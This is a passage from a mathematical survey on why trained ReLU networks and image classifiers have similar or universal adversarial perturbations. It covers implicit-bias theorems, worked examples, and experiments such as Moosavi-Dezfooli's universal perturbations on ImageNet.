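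Tsilivis and Kempe tested the formula on wide two-layer networks trained with a small learning rate, using MNIST and the car and plane images from CIFAR-10. The kernel's gradients were strongly aligned with the network's throughout training. Perturbations computed from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves, and eventually brought it to 0%. These experiments compare the kernel and the network at the same input, so they support the formula but do not measure how similar the gradients are across different inputs.

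The formula also differs from an actual network because it averages over random starting weights, which removes the function that the network computes before training. Tsilivis and Kempe often subtract this initial function from the network's output when they compare the network with the formula. But an attacker uses the gradient of the whole network, and in the high-dimensional setting of Wang and colleagues, the larger part of that gradient comes from the initial function. Two lazily trained networks with the same kernel can therefore differ in how similar their perturbations are, depending on how large their outputs were before training.

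## Does ordinary training pull the perturbations together?

In a random ReLU network, the worst-case directions at two perpendicular inputs are about 60 degrees apart, and lazy training barely changes that angle. When the hidden weights move further, every neuron's weights come to reflect the training data. Several groups have proved that, under certain conditions on the data, a single perturbation then makes the network misclassify nearly every example, even though it was trained only on unperturbed inputs. Whether the worst-case perturbations also point in similar directions depends on how many examples each neuron responds to.

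### What long training does to the weights

Many weight settings classify a training set perfectly, and the training method determines which one a network reaches. Researchers call this effect implicit bias because the loss has no term for it.

The clearest results concern gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They apply to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. A two-layer ReLU network has this property. With labels of $1$ and $-1$, the logistic and exponential losses approach zero only as the outputs grow without limit. The weights therefore keep growing after the network has classified every example correctly, and only their direction settles. Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that, once the loss is low enough for every example to be correct, this direction converges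 to a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Examples with $y_if(x_i)=1$ are on the margin. A stationary point, or KKT point (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker), satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution but need not be one. For the hidden weights, those conditions give

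$$w_j=a_j\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i .$$

The multipliers $\lambda_i$ are never negative and are zero for examples not on the margin. The factor $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active on example $i$, 0 if it is inactive, and can be anything in between if the neuron's input is exactly zero. Each neuron's weight vector is thus a weighted sum of training inputs.

Substituting this into the formula for the input gradient gives

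$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_i C_i(x)\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad C_i(x)=\lambda_i\sum_{j\ \text{active on}\ x}a_j^2\,\sigma'_{ij}.$$

The output weights now enter only as squares, so no $C_i(x)$ is negative. If the training inputs are perpendicular to each other, the gradients at any two points are at most 90 degrees apart, and none points against the common direction $\sum_i y_ix_i$. But the gradients need not be parallel, because $C_i(x)$ is large only for examples that activate the same neurons as $x$, and those examples can differ from one input to the next.

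### One perturbation for every training example

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used the KKT conditions to prove that the common direction yields a universal perturbation. They take $m$ training inputs of length $\sqrt d$, with at least a fraction $c$ of them in each class. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular. If $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, the theorem requires

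$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

At every KKT point there is then a vector $z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$, with $\eta>0$, such that subtracting $z$ from any positive example lowers its output to $-1$ or less, and adding $z$ to any negative example raises its output to 1 or more. The length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, or $\sqrt{d/m}$ when the classes are balanced.

For perpendicular inputs, $m$ can be as large as $(d+1)/3$, and the length of $z$ then stays constant as $d$ grows. For inputs drawn at random from the sphere, $p$ is typically of order $\sqrt d\log d$. This limits $m$ to about $\sqrt d/\log d$, and $z$ then has a length of about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Both lengths are far smaller than the distance between two examples, which is of order $\sqrt d$.

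A much more robust network exists for the same data. Vardi and colleagues build it with one neuron per example. Each neuron has a negative bias (a constant added to its input), so it outputs zero on all the other examples. Changing this network's prediction takes a perturbation of order $\sqrt d$.

The proof has four steps. To keep it simple, let every output weight be $1$ or $-1$, and consider a positive example.

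1. Every example is on the margin. If $x_i$ were not, its multiplier would be zero and no neuron's weights would contain it. Its output would have to come from its small inner products with the other inputs, which would require a very large coefficient on some other input $x_r$. That coefficient would push the output on $x_r$ above 1, so its multiplier would have to be zero too, which is a contradiction.
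2. Subtracting $z$ does not increase the contribution of the neurons with positive output weights. In the product of $w_j$ with $\sum_l y_lx_l$, each training input contributes $d$ from its product with itself and loses at most $mp$ to the others. The limit on $m$ keeps $d-mp$ positive.
3. By the same calculation, subtracting $z$ raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight. Some of these neurons may start out inactive, but the KKT conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be. The first stretch of the perturbation brings them all to zero or above, and from then on every further step lowers the output.
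4. The output has to fall by 2, from 1 to $-1$. The negative neurons must already produce an output of $-1$ on each of at least $cm$ negative examples, and each of these needs a total coefficient of about $1/d$ to do so. Together they make the output fall quickly enough that $\eta$ of order $1/(cm)$ is sufficient. Since $\sum_l y_lx_l$ has a length of about $\sqrt{md}$, $z$ has a length of about $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$.

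More training examples therefore make the perturbation shorter, because each of them adds another direction to which the network is sensitive.

The vector $z$ depends on the training data but not on the weights, so the same perturbation fools every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow could reach on that data set, whatever its width or starting weights. The theorem shows only that the worst-case perturbation of each example is at least as harmful as $z$. It does not identify that worst-case perturbation.

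### A worked example

Vardi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with $d$ inputs, $x_i=\sqrt d\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in coordinate $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The first half are positive and the rest negative. (With $d$ examples, the data set is about three times larger than the theorem allows, but the calculation is exact.)

The robust network has a neuron for each example, with weights $2x_i/d$, bias $-1$ and output weight $y_i$. On input $x_i$, the neuron for that example receives $2-1=1$ and all the others receive $-1$. A perturbation shorter than $\sqrt d/2$ cannot turn off that neuron or turn on any other.

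Now remove the biases and halve the weights to $x_i/d$. The outputs on the training inputs are still $1$ and $-1$, but every neuron's input on every other example is now exactly zero, so the slightest push can activate it. Take a positive example and add

$$z=\frac4d\sum_{j>d/2}x_j .$$

Each of the $d/2$ negative neurons now receives $4/d$, so together they subtract 2 and the output falls from 1 to $-1$. The perturbation $z$ has length $2\sqrt2$ for every $d$, and half that length is enough to bring the output to zero. With $d=1{,}000$, the robust network withstands perturbations of length up to about 15.8, while this one fails at about 1.4.

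The fragile network is nevertheless the better solution to the margin problem, because the norm being minimized includes the biases and the robust network's biases are large relative to its weights. At $d=1{,}000$, the robust network's weight vectors have a length of only 0.063, while its biases have size 1. Scaling a neuron's hidden weights and bias up and its output weight down by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. With the scaling that minimizes the norm, half the squared weight norm is about 1,000 for the robust network and about 32 for the fragile one.

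The worst-case perturbations of the fragile network can also be calculated exactly. For a positive example $x_i$, the worst direction is $-e_i$ plus the sum of all the negative examples' coordinate vectors. Two positive examples share nearly all of this direction, so their perturbations have a cosine of $d/(d+2)$, or 0.998 at $d=1{,}000$. For negative examples, the worst direction runs along the positive examples' coordinates instead. Even after correcting for sign, the cosine between perturbations of opposite classes is only $4/(d+2)$, or 0.004. The universal direction $\sum_iy_ix_i$ is about 45 degrees from both classes' worst directions, so a perturbation along it needs a length of about 2, compared with about 1.41 in the worst case. This network therefore has the same effect size for every example and a universal perturbation, but no single worst-case direction.

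### Widths from 100 to 8,000

Vardi and colleagues also tested larger data sets than their theorem covers. They drew inputs from the sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, with $d$ from 100 to 1,000, and gave them random labels. The number of examples ranged from $d^{0.5}$ to $d^{1.5}$, and the theorem covers only the smallest of these sizes. They trained two-layer networks of width 1,000 with the exponential loss until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. Because the gradients become so small, they raised the learning rate by a tenth every 100 iterations.

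An example counted as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest, and $z$ was computed from those examples. In every setting, a single $z$ much shorter than $\sqrt d$ changed the predictions on all the margin examples. All the examples were on the margin when there were $d^{0.5}$ of them, and at least 92% were in the larger data sets, so one small perturbation changed the network's predictions on almost the entire training set.

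In the next experiment, the number of examples equaled $d$ and the width varied from 100 to 8,000. The perturbation length needed to change all the margin examples' predictions stayed nearly the same, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that width causes universal perturbations. Extra width did not prevent them either. The robust construction needs one neuron per example, so at $d=1{,}000$ it does not fit in a network of width 100, but training did not produce it even at width 8,000, where it fits easily.

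This experiment measured the length needed along one fixed direction, not the angle between the worst-case perturbations of different examples. Those two quantities do not vary together in the worked example, so width could still affect the angle.

### How soon training gets there

The KKT theorem describes the limit of infinite training, and the approach to it can be extremely slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two neurons and two training points, at $-1$ and $1$ on a line. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards the midpoint, which is the most robust place. But for almost every starting point, its distance from the midpoint after $t$ steps shrinks only like $1/\ln t$, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps.

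Networks trained for a finite time satisfy the KKT conditions only approximately, as *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) derives similar approximate conditions for a wider class of deep networks. The conditions also depend on the optimiser. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin problems that measure the weights in other norms. In these problems, the weighted sum in the conditions equals a subgradient (a generalised derivative) of half the squared norm, rather than the weights themselves. Neurons then need not be weighted sums of training inputs, and the proof of Vardi and colleagues no longer applies as it stands.

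### From single examples to clusters

Requiring nearly perpendicular inputs restricts the theorem to small data sets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) requires only the cluster centres to be nearly perpendicular. The data come from $k$ clusters whose centres $\mu_j$ have length $\sqrt d$, and all the points in a cluster share a label $y_j$. The spread within a cluster can be as large as its centre's distance from the origin. The training set can have many more than $d$ examples, and needs at least $k\ln^2 d$, enough to sample every cluster.

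With high probability over the training set, every KKT point classifies new examples well. But adding or subtracting a single vector $z\propto\sum_jy_j\mu_j$, depending on the class, changes the prediction on almost all new examples. For balanced classes, the length of $z$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, or about $d^{1/4}$ when there are $\sqrt d$ clusters (up to logarithmic factors). As before, there is a network that withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The result holds for any width.

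Frei and colleagues explain this sensitivity by comparing the trained networks with the linear classifier $w=\frac1d\sum_jy_j\mu_j$. Its output on a typical example is of order 1, but $w$ has a length of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ because it sums over all $k$ centres. A perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ can therefore change the prediction. Networks at KKT points are nonlinear, but they are also sensitive to all $k$ centres at once, whereas the robust network responds to only one centre near each example.

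### Feature averaging

The comparison suggests that the hidden neurons might themselves be averages. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that a sufficiently wide ReLU network, trained from small starting weights, ends up close to a multiple of

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_+\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u_-\cdot x),$$

where $u_+$ and $u_-$ are the sums of the positive and negative cluster centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this for logistic loss, perpendicular centres and fixed output weights. Every neuron's weight vector ends up close to a multiple of $u_+$ or $u_-$, with nearly equal weight on each cluster. The proof covers a finite period of training, from about $1/\eta$ steps (where $\eta$ is the learning rate) to about $\exp(\sqrt k)$, so it does not rely on the slow approach to a KKT point. It does need a very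 high input dimension, of at least order $k^{10}$.

Almost no examples withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ in such a network. A short calculation for $F$ shows that its worst-case perturbations also line up. With balanced classes and noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the worst-case perturbation of almost every example lies along $u_+-u_-$ once the budget exceeds a few units, well below the $\sqrt{d/k}$ at which predictions start to change. The agreement is weaker for much smaller budgets, because the noise leaves the negative neuron active on only about half of the positive examples. The gradient is $u_+-u_-$ on those examples and $u_+$, which is 45 degrees away, on the rest.

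### How many examples each neuron covers

Training need not average over all the examples. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, study training on perpendicular inputs with squared loss and very small starting weights. A neuron that is inactive on an example receives no signal from it, so each neuron grows towards the label-weighted sum of the same-sign inputs on which it was active at the start. The neurons switch on one at a time. The first fits all the examples it covers, and later ones divide up the remaining examples. The loss stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly whenever a new neuron switches on. In one run with 64 examples and six neurons, the drops came at the times Town and colleagues had computed in advance.

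A randomly initialised neuron is active on about half of its class, so in a network of moderate width several neurons share each class. Earlier work that Town and colleagues cite showed that the network reaches the smallest possible weights when its width is exponential in the number of examples, but not at much smaller widths. Town and colleagues prove that at moderate width the squared weight norm is still within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

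The worked example can show how this affects the perturbations. Keep the same perpendicular inputs and a network without biases, but let each neuron cover a fraction $q$ of its class. After correcting for sign, the cosine between the worst-case perturbations of two examples is 1 if they share a neuron, $1/(1+q)$ if they belong to the same class but different neurons, and $2q/(1+q)$ if they belong to opposite classes. For $d=1{,}000$ this gives:

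| Share of its class each neuron covers | Half the squared weight norm | Cosine, same class, different neurons | Cosine, opposite classes | Cosine with $\sum_i y_ix_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 32 | 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.71 |
| One tenth | 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Half | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| All | 1.4 | one neuron per class | 1 | 1 |

Networks with smaller weights tend to have broader neurons, meaning neurons that are active on more of a class, and these bring the perturbations of opposite classes together. Since implicit bias favours small weights, ordinary training pulls the perturbations towards one line in this setting. A wider network is more likely to start with a neuron that is active on most of a class, but covering a whole class this way requires exponential width.

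Li and colleagues get complete averaging with a number of neurons only proportional to $k$. A likely reason is that their clusters are noisy. Even if a neuron is inactive at a cluster's centre, some of the cluster's examples still activate it and pull its weights towards that centre.

### Is averaging the cause of fragility?

Li and colleagues argue that feature averaging is a main cause of non-robustness, and they tested this by changing the labels. They prove that if each training example is labelled with its cluster instead of only its class, each neuron's weights align with one centre and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. They also trained ResNet-18 classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either the ten original labels or two merged ones, and the networks trained on ten labels were more robust on the two-class task. More detailed labels do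 not guarantee robustness, since Li and colleagues also construct a network that fits such labels with near-zero loss but mixes the centres and remains fragile.

Giving each input its own neuron is not sufficient for robustness either. The fragile network in the worked example does this, and a perturbation of length 1.41 still makes it misclassify an input. Averaging all the inputs of each class lowers that length only to 1, whereas adding biases to the separate neurons raises it to about 15.8. The robust networks all have a way to keep the effects of many weakly activated neurons from adding up. Vardi, Frei and their colleagues use negative biases for this, and the softmax function, which turns outputs into probabilities, has a similar effect in the network that Li and colleagues train on cluster labels.

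Min and Vidal change the activation instead. Their polynomial ReLU raises a neuron's positive input to a power $p$, with a correction for the length of its weight vector. Suppose the centres have length 1 and a perturbation activates many wrong neurons by small amounts. With an ordinary ReLU, these amounts can add up to about $\sqrt{K/2}$ times the perturbation's length for $K$ balanced clusters. With $p=2$, the network adds their squares instead, and the total cannot exceed the perturbation's squared length. This raises the critical perturbation length from $1/\sqrt K$ to about 0.71, the most any classifier can withstand on such data.

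Min and Vidal proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025) that gradient flow from small starting weights reaches a nearly optimal classifier when the clusters are tight and the network uses a polynomial ReLU with $p>2$. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the polynomial ReLU with $p=3$ came close to the optimum. A ReLU network of width 200 was far from optimal, and neither a depth of 4 nor a tanh activation fixed this.

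Another explanation for fragility is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows in synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. Superposition cannot explain all fragility, because the cluster theorems assume far more dimensions than clusters, and the trained networks are still fragile.

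### Directions that training never touches

A universal perturbation can also remain from the random starting weights. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study data that lie in a lower-dimensional linear subspace of the input space. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. Real images roughly fit this description. In MNIST, for example, 86 of the 784 dimensions account for 90% of the variance.

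Melamed and colleagues train only the hidden weights $w_j$, and their output weights $a_j$ all have the same size. Let $\hat w_j$ be the part of $w_j$ outside the subspace. They prove that moving any point of the subspace far enough along $\sum_j\mathrm{sign}(a_j)\,\hat w_j$, with the sign chosen to oppose the output, changes the prediction. Apart from that sign, the direction is the same for every input. The required distance is proportional to the size of the output and grows as fewer of the helpful neurons are active.

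This universal direction includes every neuron. It is the shared part of the random network's gradient, restricted to directions outside the data, and Melamed and colleagues point out that it differs from the input gradient. Their proof would not work with the input gradient, because it could not then rule out inactive neurons switching on and undoing the effect.

The proof also requires $\ell\ge32(N-1)\log(N^2d)$, where $N$ is the width. With 784 input dimensions, that allows at most three neurons. The theorem therefore has little bearing on wide networks, though Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation. Their lower bound on the gradient outside the subspace has no such limit on width.

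Under the theorem's condition, the vectors $\hat w_j$ are nearly perpendicular and about equally long, so the part of an input's gradient outside the subspace behaves much as in a random network. Its cosine with the universal direction is again about 0.71 if half of the neurons are active. For two inputs with equally many active neurons, the cosine between these parts of their gradients is the fraction of active neurons they share. Training doesn't change any $\hat w_j$, but it can change this fraction because the trained part of the weights determines which neurons are active. If positive and negative examples come to activate separate sets of neurons, the parts of their gradients outside the subspace become perpendicular to each other, but the universal perturbation still works on both.

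Smaller starting weights reduce this vulnerability. So does a penalty on the squared weights, which makes the untouched part of the weights decay at every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When they reduced the scale of the first layer's starting weights, attacks outside the subspace had to move an image farther to succeed. The change had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, where training had shaped the weights.

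## How similar are perturbations in measured networks?

Theory allows almost any degree of similarity between the worst-case perturbations in a wide network. Experiments on trained image classifiers have found structure that many images share. But in much of this work, researchers looked for universal perturbations, which can exist even when the worst-case directions are almost perpendicular.

### How to measure similarity

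A researcher can compare the directions of the worst-case perturbations of $n$ examples if all are computed for one pair of classes, in the same norm and with the same budget. Each perturbation is divided by its Euclidean length, so that all have equal weight, and multiplied by its sign $s_i$. The cosines between the resulting vectors measure how similar their directions are.

Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of size about $1/\sqrt d$. This baseline is 0.018 for CIFAR-10 images (3,072 dimensions) and 0.0026 for ImageNet photographs (about 150,000 dimensions). Cosines can be far above the baseline even when the directions are nearly perpendicular. On ImageNet, for example, a cosine of 0.05 would be about 19 times the baseline, but the two directions would still be 87 degrees apart.

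Singular values summarise all the pairs at once. If the $n$ normalised perturbations are the columns of a matrix, the squares of its singular values add up to $n$. The largest square divided by $n$ is the share of the variance (here, the total squared length) along the best common line. This share is 1 when the perturbations are perfectly aligned and $1/n$ when they are mutually perpendicular. Reversing the sign of a column doesn't change the singular values, so the measure needs no sign correction.

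As an example, take four perturbations, two from each class, of the form

$$\delta_i=s_i\,(0.8\,u+0.6\,e_i),$$

where $u$ and the four vectors $e_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The cosine is 0.64 within a class and $-0.64$ between classes. Without sign correction, the mean over the six pairs is $-0.21$. For 1,000 examples of the same form it is $-0.0006$, which looks like no similarity at all. After sign correction, every pair has a cosine of 0.64. The best common line accounts for 73% of the variance with four examples and 64% with 1,000, with or without the correction.

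Subtracting the mean, as principal component analysis does, can invalidate this measurement. Once the signs agree, the mean contains the shared part $0.8\,u$, and subtracting it leaves only the sample-specific parts. With 1,000 examples, the top share drops from 64% to 0.1%.

With a large budget, perturbations follow the gradient less closely, and a low cosine may only reflect where each search started. When Mądry and colleagues repeated the search on one image, the end points were about as far from each other as random points in the allowed region. The cosine between two searches on the same image is therefore a useful ceiling, since there is no reason to expect perturbations of different images to agree more closely. For small budgets, comparing input gradients avoids the problem.

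Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the harmful directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images in two residual networks. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly and smoothly from each direction to the next, and it usually stayed short along random combinations of them. Two images could therefore share many harmful directions even if their worst ones are perpendicular. However, they built a separate subspace for each image, and the distances do not show how much these subspaces overlap.

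### One perturbation for 50,000 photographs

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built universal perturbations for six ImageNet classifiers. Their algorithm makes repeated passes through 10,000 images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to the perturbation, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the size limit.

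A single "universal" perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, changed the predictions on 82% to 90% of 50,000 new images. When the limit was instead 10 on the largest coordinate, on a scale of roughly 0 to 255, the range was 78% to 94%. For the network CaffeNet, a random perturbation of length 2,000 changed only 10% of the predictions. A perturbation made for one image, or the sum of many such perturbations, also changed far fewer predictions on other images than the universal perturbation did. This is hard to reconcile with all images sharing a single worst direction.

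The perturbation lengths also suggest that high fooling rates require only a weak common component. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. This is $\sqrt d$ times a typical image's distance to the boundary, so with 150,000 dimensions that distance is about 52. The universal perturbation has a length of 2,000, roughly 40 times that distance. If the boundary is flat near the image, a vector of length 2,000 crosses it when its cosine with the image's own smallest perturbation exceeds 0.026. This threshold is ten times the random baseline, but it corresponds to an angle of 88.5 degrees.

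Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared the directions of the smallest perturbations for many validation images on CaffeNet. Each of these perturbations is normal to the decision boundary where the two meet. The team normalised the vectors and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix, which fell much faster than those for random vectors. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the top 100 singular directions changed the predictions on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector.

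The normals therefore lie largely in a subspace with far fewer than 150,000 dimensions, but they need not point in similar directions within it. If they were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the cosine between two of them would typically be about 0.1. A random vector in that subspace would have a cosine above 0.026 with about 40% of them, close to the measured 38%. This agreement may be partly coincidental, since distances to the boundary vary from image to image.

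The universal perturbations are not unique either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the images, and the pairwise cosines between them were at most 0.1.

### When the boundary curves towards the image

In a second paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) argue that a common subspace of normals is only part of the explanation. They first assume that the boundary is flat near every image, that each image is at distance 1 from it, and that the normals lie in an $m$-dimensional subspace. They prove that some vector of length at most $\sqrt{em}/\delta$ then fools the classifier on a fraction $1-\delta$ of images, if the attacker may choose its sign for each image.

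For deep networks, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes. With $m=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.15$, the bound is about 350 times the distance to the boundary, but the measured perturbation was only about 40 times that distance. Part of this gap comes from the proof, which considers a random vector in the subspace rather than the best one.

Their second model allows the boundary to curve. Suppose an image is at distance 1 from the boundary, which bends towards it, so that after a move of length $t$ perpendicular to the image's smallest perturbation, the remaining distance is $1-\kappa t^2/2$. A perpendicular step of length $\sqrt{2/\kappa}$ therefore reaches the boundary. With $\kappa=0.02$, that step has length 10. A step of the same length in the opposite direction also reaches the boundary, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a sign. If the boundary bends this way along the same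 direction for many images, that direction gives a universal perturbation, even if the images' own worst directions differ.

They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They used 100 images to estimate the directions in which the boundary curved most strongly towards the images on average. Random vectors from the span of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of validation images. Their 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse. For this network, at least, shared curvature explains universal perturbations better than shared normals do.

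Paiton and colleagues later computed curvatures near 50 test images with a formula that, they argue, corrects errors in earlier estimates. In ordinarily trained networks, the mean curvature tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bent away from the image. Every boundary point still had some directions of positive curvature, so different images could still share a few of them. But they measured curvature in the full input space, in random subspaces and in each image's own subspace, and none of these measurements shows whether different images share a curved direction.

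### Why a few directions work on many inputs

Khrulkov and Oseledets compute universal perturbations from a network's derivatives in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017). They take the Jacobian of a hidden layer, which is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the input, at each of 64 images. They then stack the 64 matrices and look for the perturbation that changes the layer's outputs most over all the images. With Euclidean norms, this would be the top singular vector of the stack, but they use a generalised singular vector suited to a budget on the perturbation's largest coordinate.

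With a budget of 10, the best perturbation for each network changed 60% of predictions for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50 on 50,000 images. A VGG-19 perturbation made from only 16 images still changed 56%. The best VGG-19 perturbation also worked better on the other two networks than the perturbations made for them, changing 60% of predictions for VGG-16 and 47% for ResNet-50.

Layers near the input generally gave the best results, and many of the perturbations contained edge-like patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disturbs them whatever the photograph shows. The images do share this sensitivity, but the method finds the direction that works best across a batch of images, and each image's own worst direction could be far from it.

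Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when such a compromise must succeed against a two-class network. They take the directions of the input gradients on one side of the boundary and compute their covariance matrix. Let $s_k$ be the sum of its $k$ largest eigenvalues. On average, at least a fraction $s_k$ of a gradient direction's squared length lies in the span of the top $k$ eigenvectors, so only a limited share of inputs can have much less than that. For any $\alpha$ below $\sqrt{s_k}$, the share of inputs whose gradient direction has a component shorter than $\alpha$ in this span is at most

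$$\frac{1-s_k}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

If the top eigenvalue is 0.8, for example, at least 69% of the gradients have an absolute cosine of 0.6 or more with a single line. For these gradients' inputs, where the network is nearly linear, a perturbation along that line needs to be at most 1.67 times as long as the input's own worst-case perturbation to have the same effect. A large top eigenvalue is therefore much stronger evidence of similar directions than a high fooling rate.

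The covariance matrix in the theorem subtracts the mean gradient direction, which is the drawback described above. In a linear model all the gradients are equal, so the matrix is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, even though perturbing along one direction changes the model's prediction on every input. The same argument works without subtracting the mean, and that version would also capture the direction the gradients share.

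Dohmatob and colleagues computed the eigenvalues from 1,000 examples in several small networks, including two-layer ReLU networks of width 100, either fully random or with only the output weights trained, and a LeNet trained to tell handwritten 0s from 8s. In each case the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others. As the perturbation budget increased, perturbations along its eigenvector fooled the network on a rapidly growing share of test inputs. The gradients had a dominant common line even after the mean was removed, though the experiments covered only small two-class problems.

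### Shared perturbations and individual ones

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found large differences between universal perturbations and those made for single images. If the worst-case perturbations of different images were nearly parallel, a universal perturbation would closely resemble each of them. They used ResNet-18 networks and ten groups of ImageNet classes, and optimized every perturbation to push images towards a chosen target class. They used the same kind of gradient search for both types, so the main difference in how the perturbations were made was whether one had to work for many images.

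The universal perturbations contained recognisable patterns, such as birds and the heads of dogs and cats, whereas the individual ones looked like noise to people. Shifting an individual perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success rate to 10%, which is chance level. Universal perturbations still worked to some extent after such shifts.

Park and colleagues then tested how much useful information each type of perturbation contains. They assigned every training image a random target class, added a perturbation towards that class and relabelled the image as that class. A new network could learn these labels only from the perturbations. It reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained with individual perturbations and 23.2% with universal ones. Accuracy was 57.1% when each perturbation had to work for two images and 21.8% when it had to work for 32.

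Individual perturbations therefore contain much that shared ones lack, even when all of them push towards the same class. Part of the drop may have another cause, since a network trained repeatedly on the same few patterns can memorise them without learning anything useful about images. The experiments do not give the angle between the two types of perturbation, but they make near-perfect alignment unlikely in these networks.

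### Recovering the label from the perturbation

In *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) gave each perturbation the label of its image and asked whether a linear classifier could recover the labels. With two classes, this requires a vector $v$ such that $v\cdot(y_i\delta_i) > 0$ for every example.

They prove that $v=-W^\top\theta$ works with high probability for one-step perturbations in a random two-layer ReLU network, unless the number of examples is exponentially large in the width or the input dimension. Apart from its sign and a factor of 2, this vector is the shared part of the input gradient in the random features model. The proof reduces to showing that the shared part has a positive inner product with the gradient at every example. In their scaling, this inner product is close to $1/2$, $W^\top\theta$ has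 length about 1, and the gradient has length about 0.71. The cosine between the two vectors is therefore about 0.71, as before. A second theorem extends the result to lazily trained networks.

Linear separability is a much weaker property than alignment. Suppose each sign-corrected perturbation has a cosine of 0.1 with $v$, and the remaining parts are unrelated to one another. A linear classifier then gets every label right, even though the cosine between two perturbations is only 0.01. Separability also means little when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because a linear classifier can then fit almost any labels. CIFAR-10 does not have this problem, since it has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions.

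Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed one-step perturbations every 10 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.001, chosen to keep the weights near their starting values, a linear classifier fitted the perturbations perfectly throughout training and also did well on the perturbations of test images. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fit became worse, but a linear classifier was still more accurate on the perturbations than on the original images.

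They attribute the weaker result to weights that have moved further from their starting values and to last-layer errors that have become smaller and less regular. To test the second explanation, they made the output probabilities more uniform when computing the perturbations, without changing the weights, and separability improved. This makes sense with ten classes, because the loss gradient mixes the gradients of the class outputs in proportions that depend on the errors. When the probabilities are nearly uniform, all images of one class get almost the same mixture, whereas a trained network's probabilities differ from image to image. Some of the dissimilarity between perturbations can therefore come from the classes they involve rather than from the network's geometry.

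Varying the number of search steps from 5 to 100 made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations of an adversarially trained network were substantially easier to separate than those of an ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger errors at the last layer are again the reason.

### Low rank within a single image

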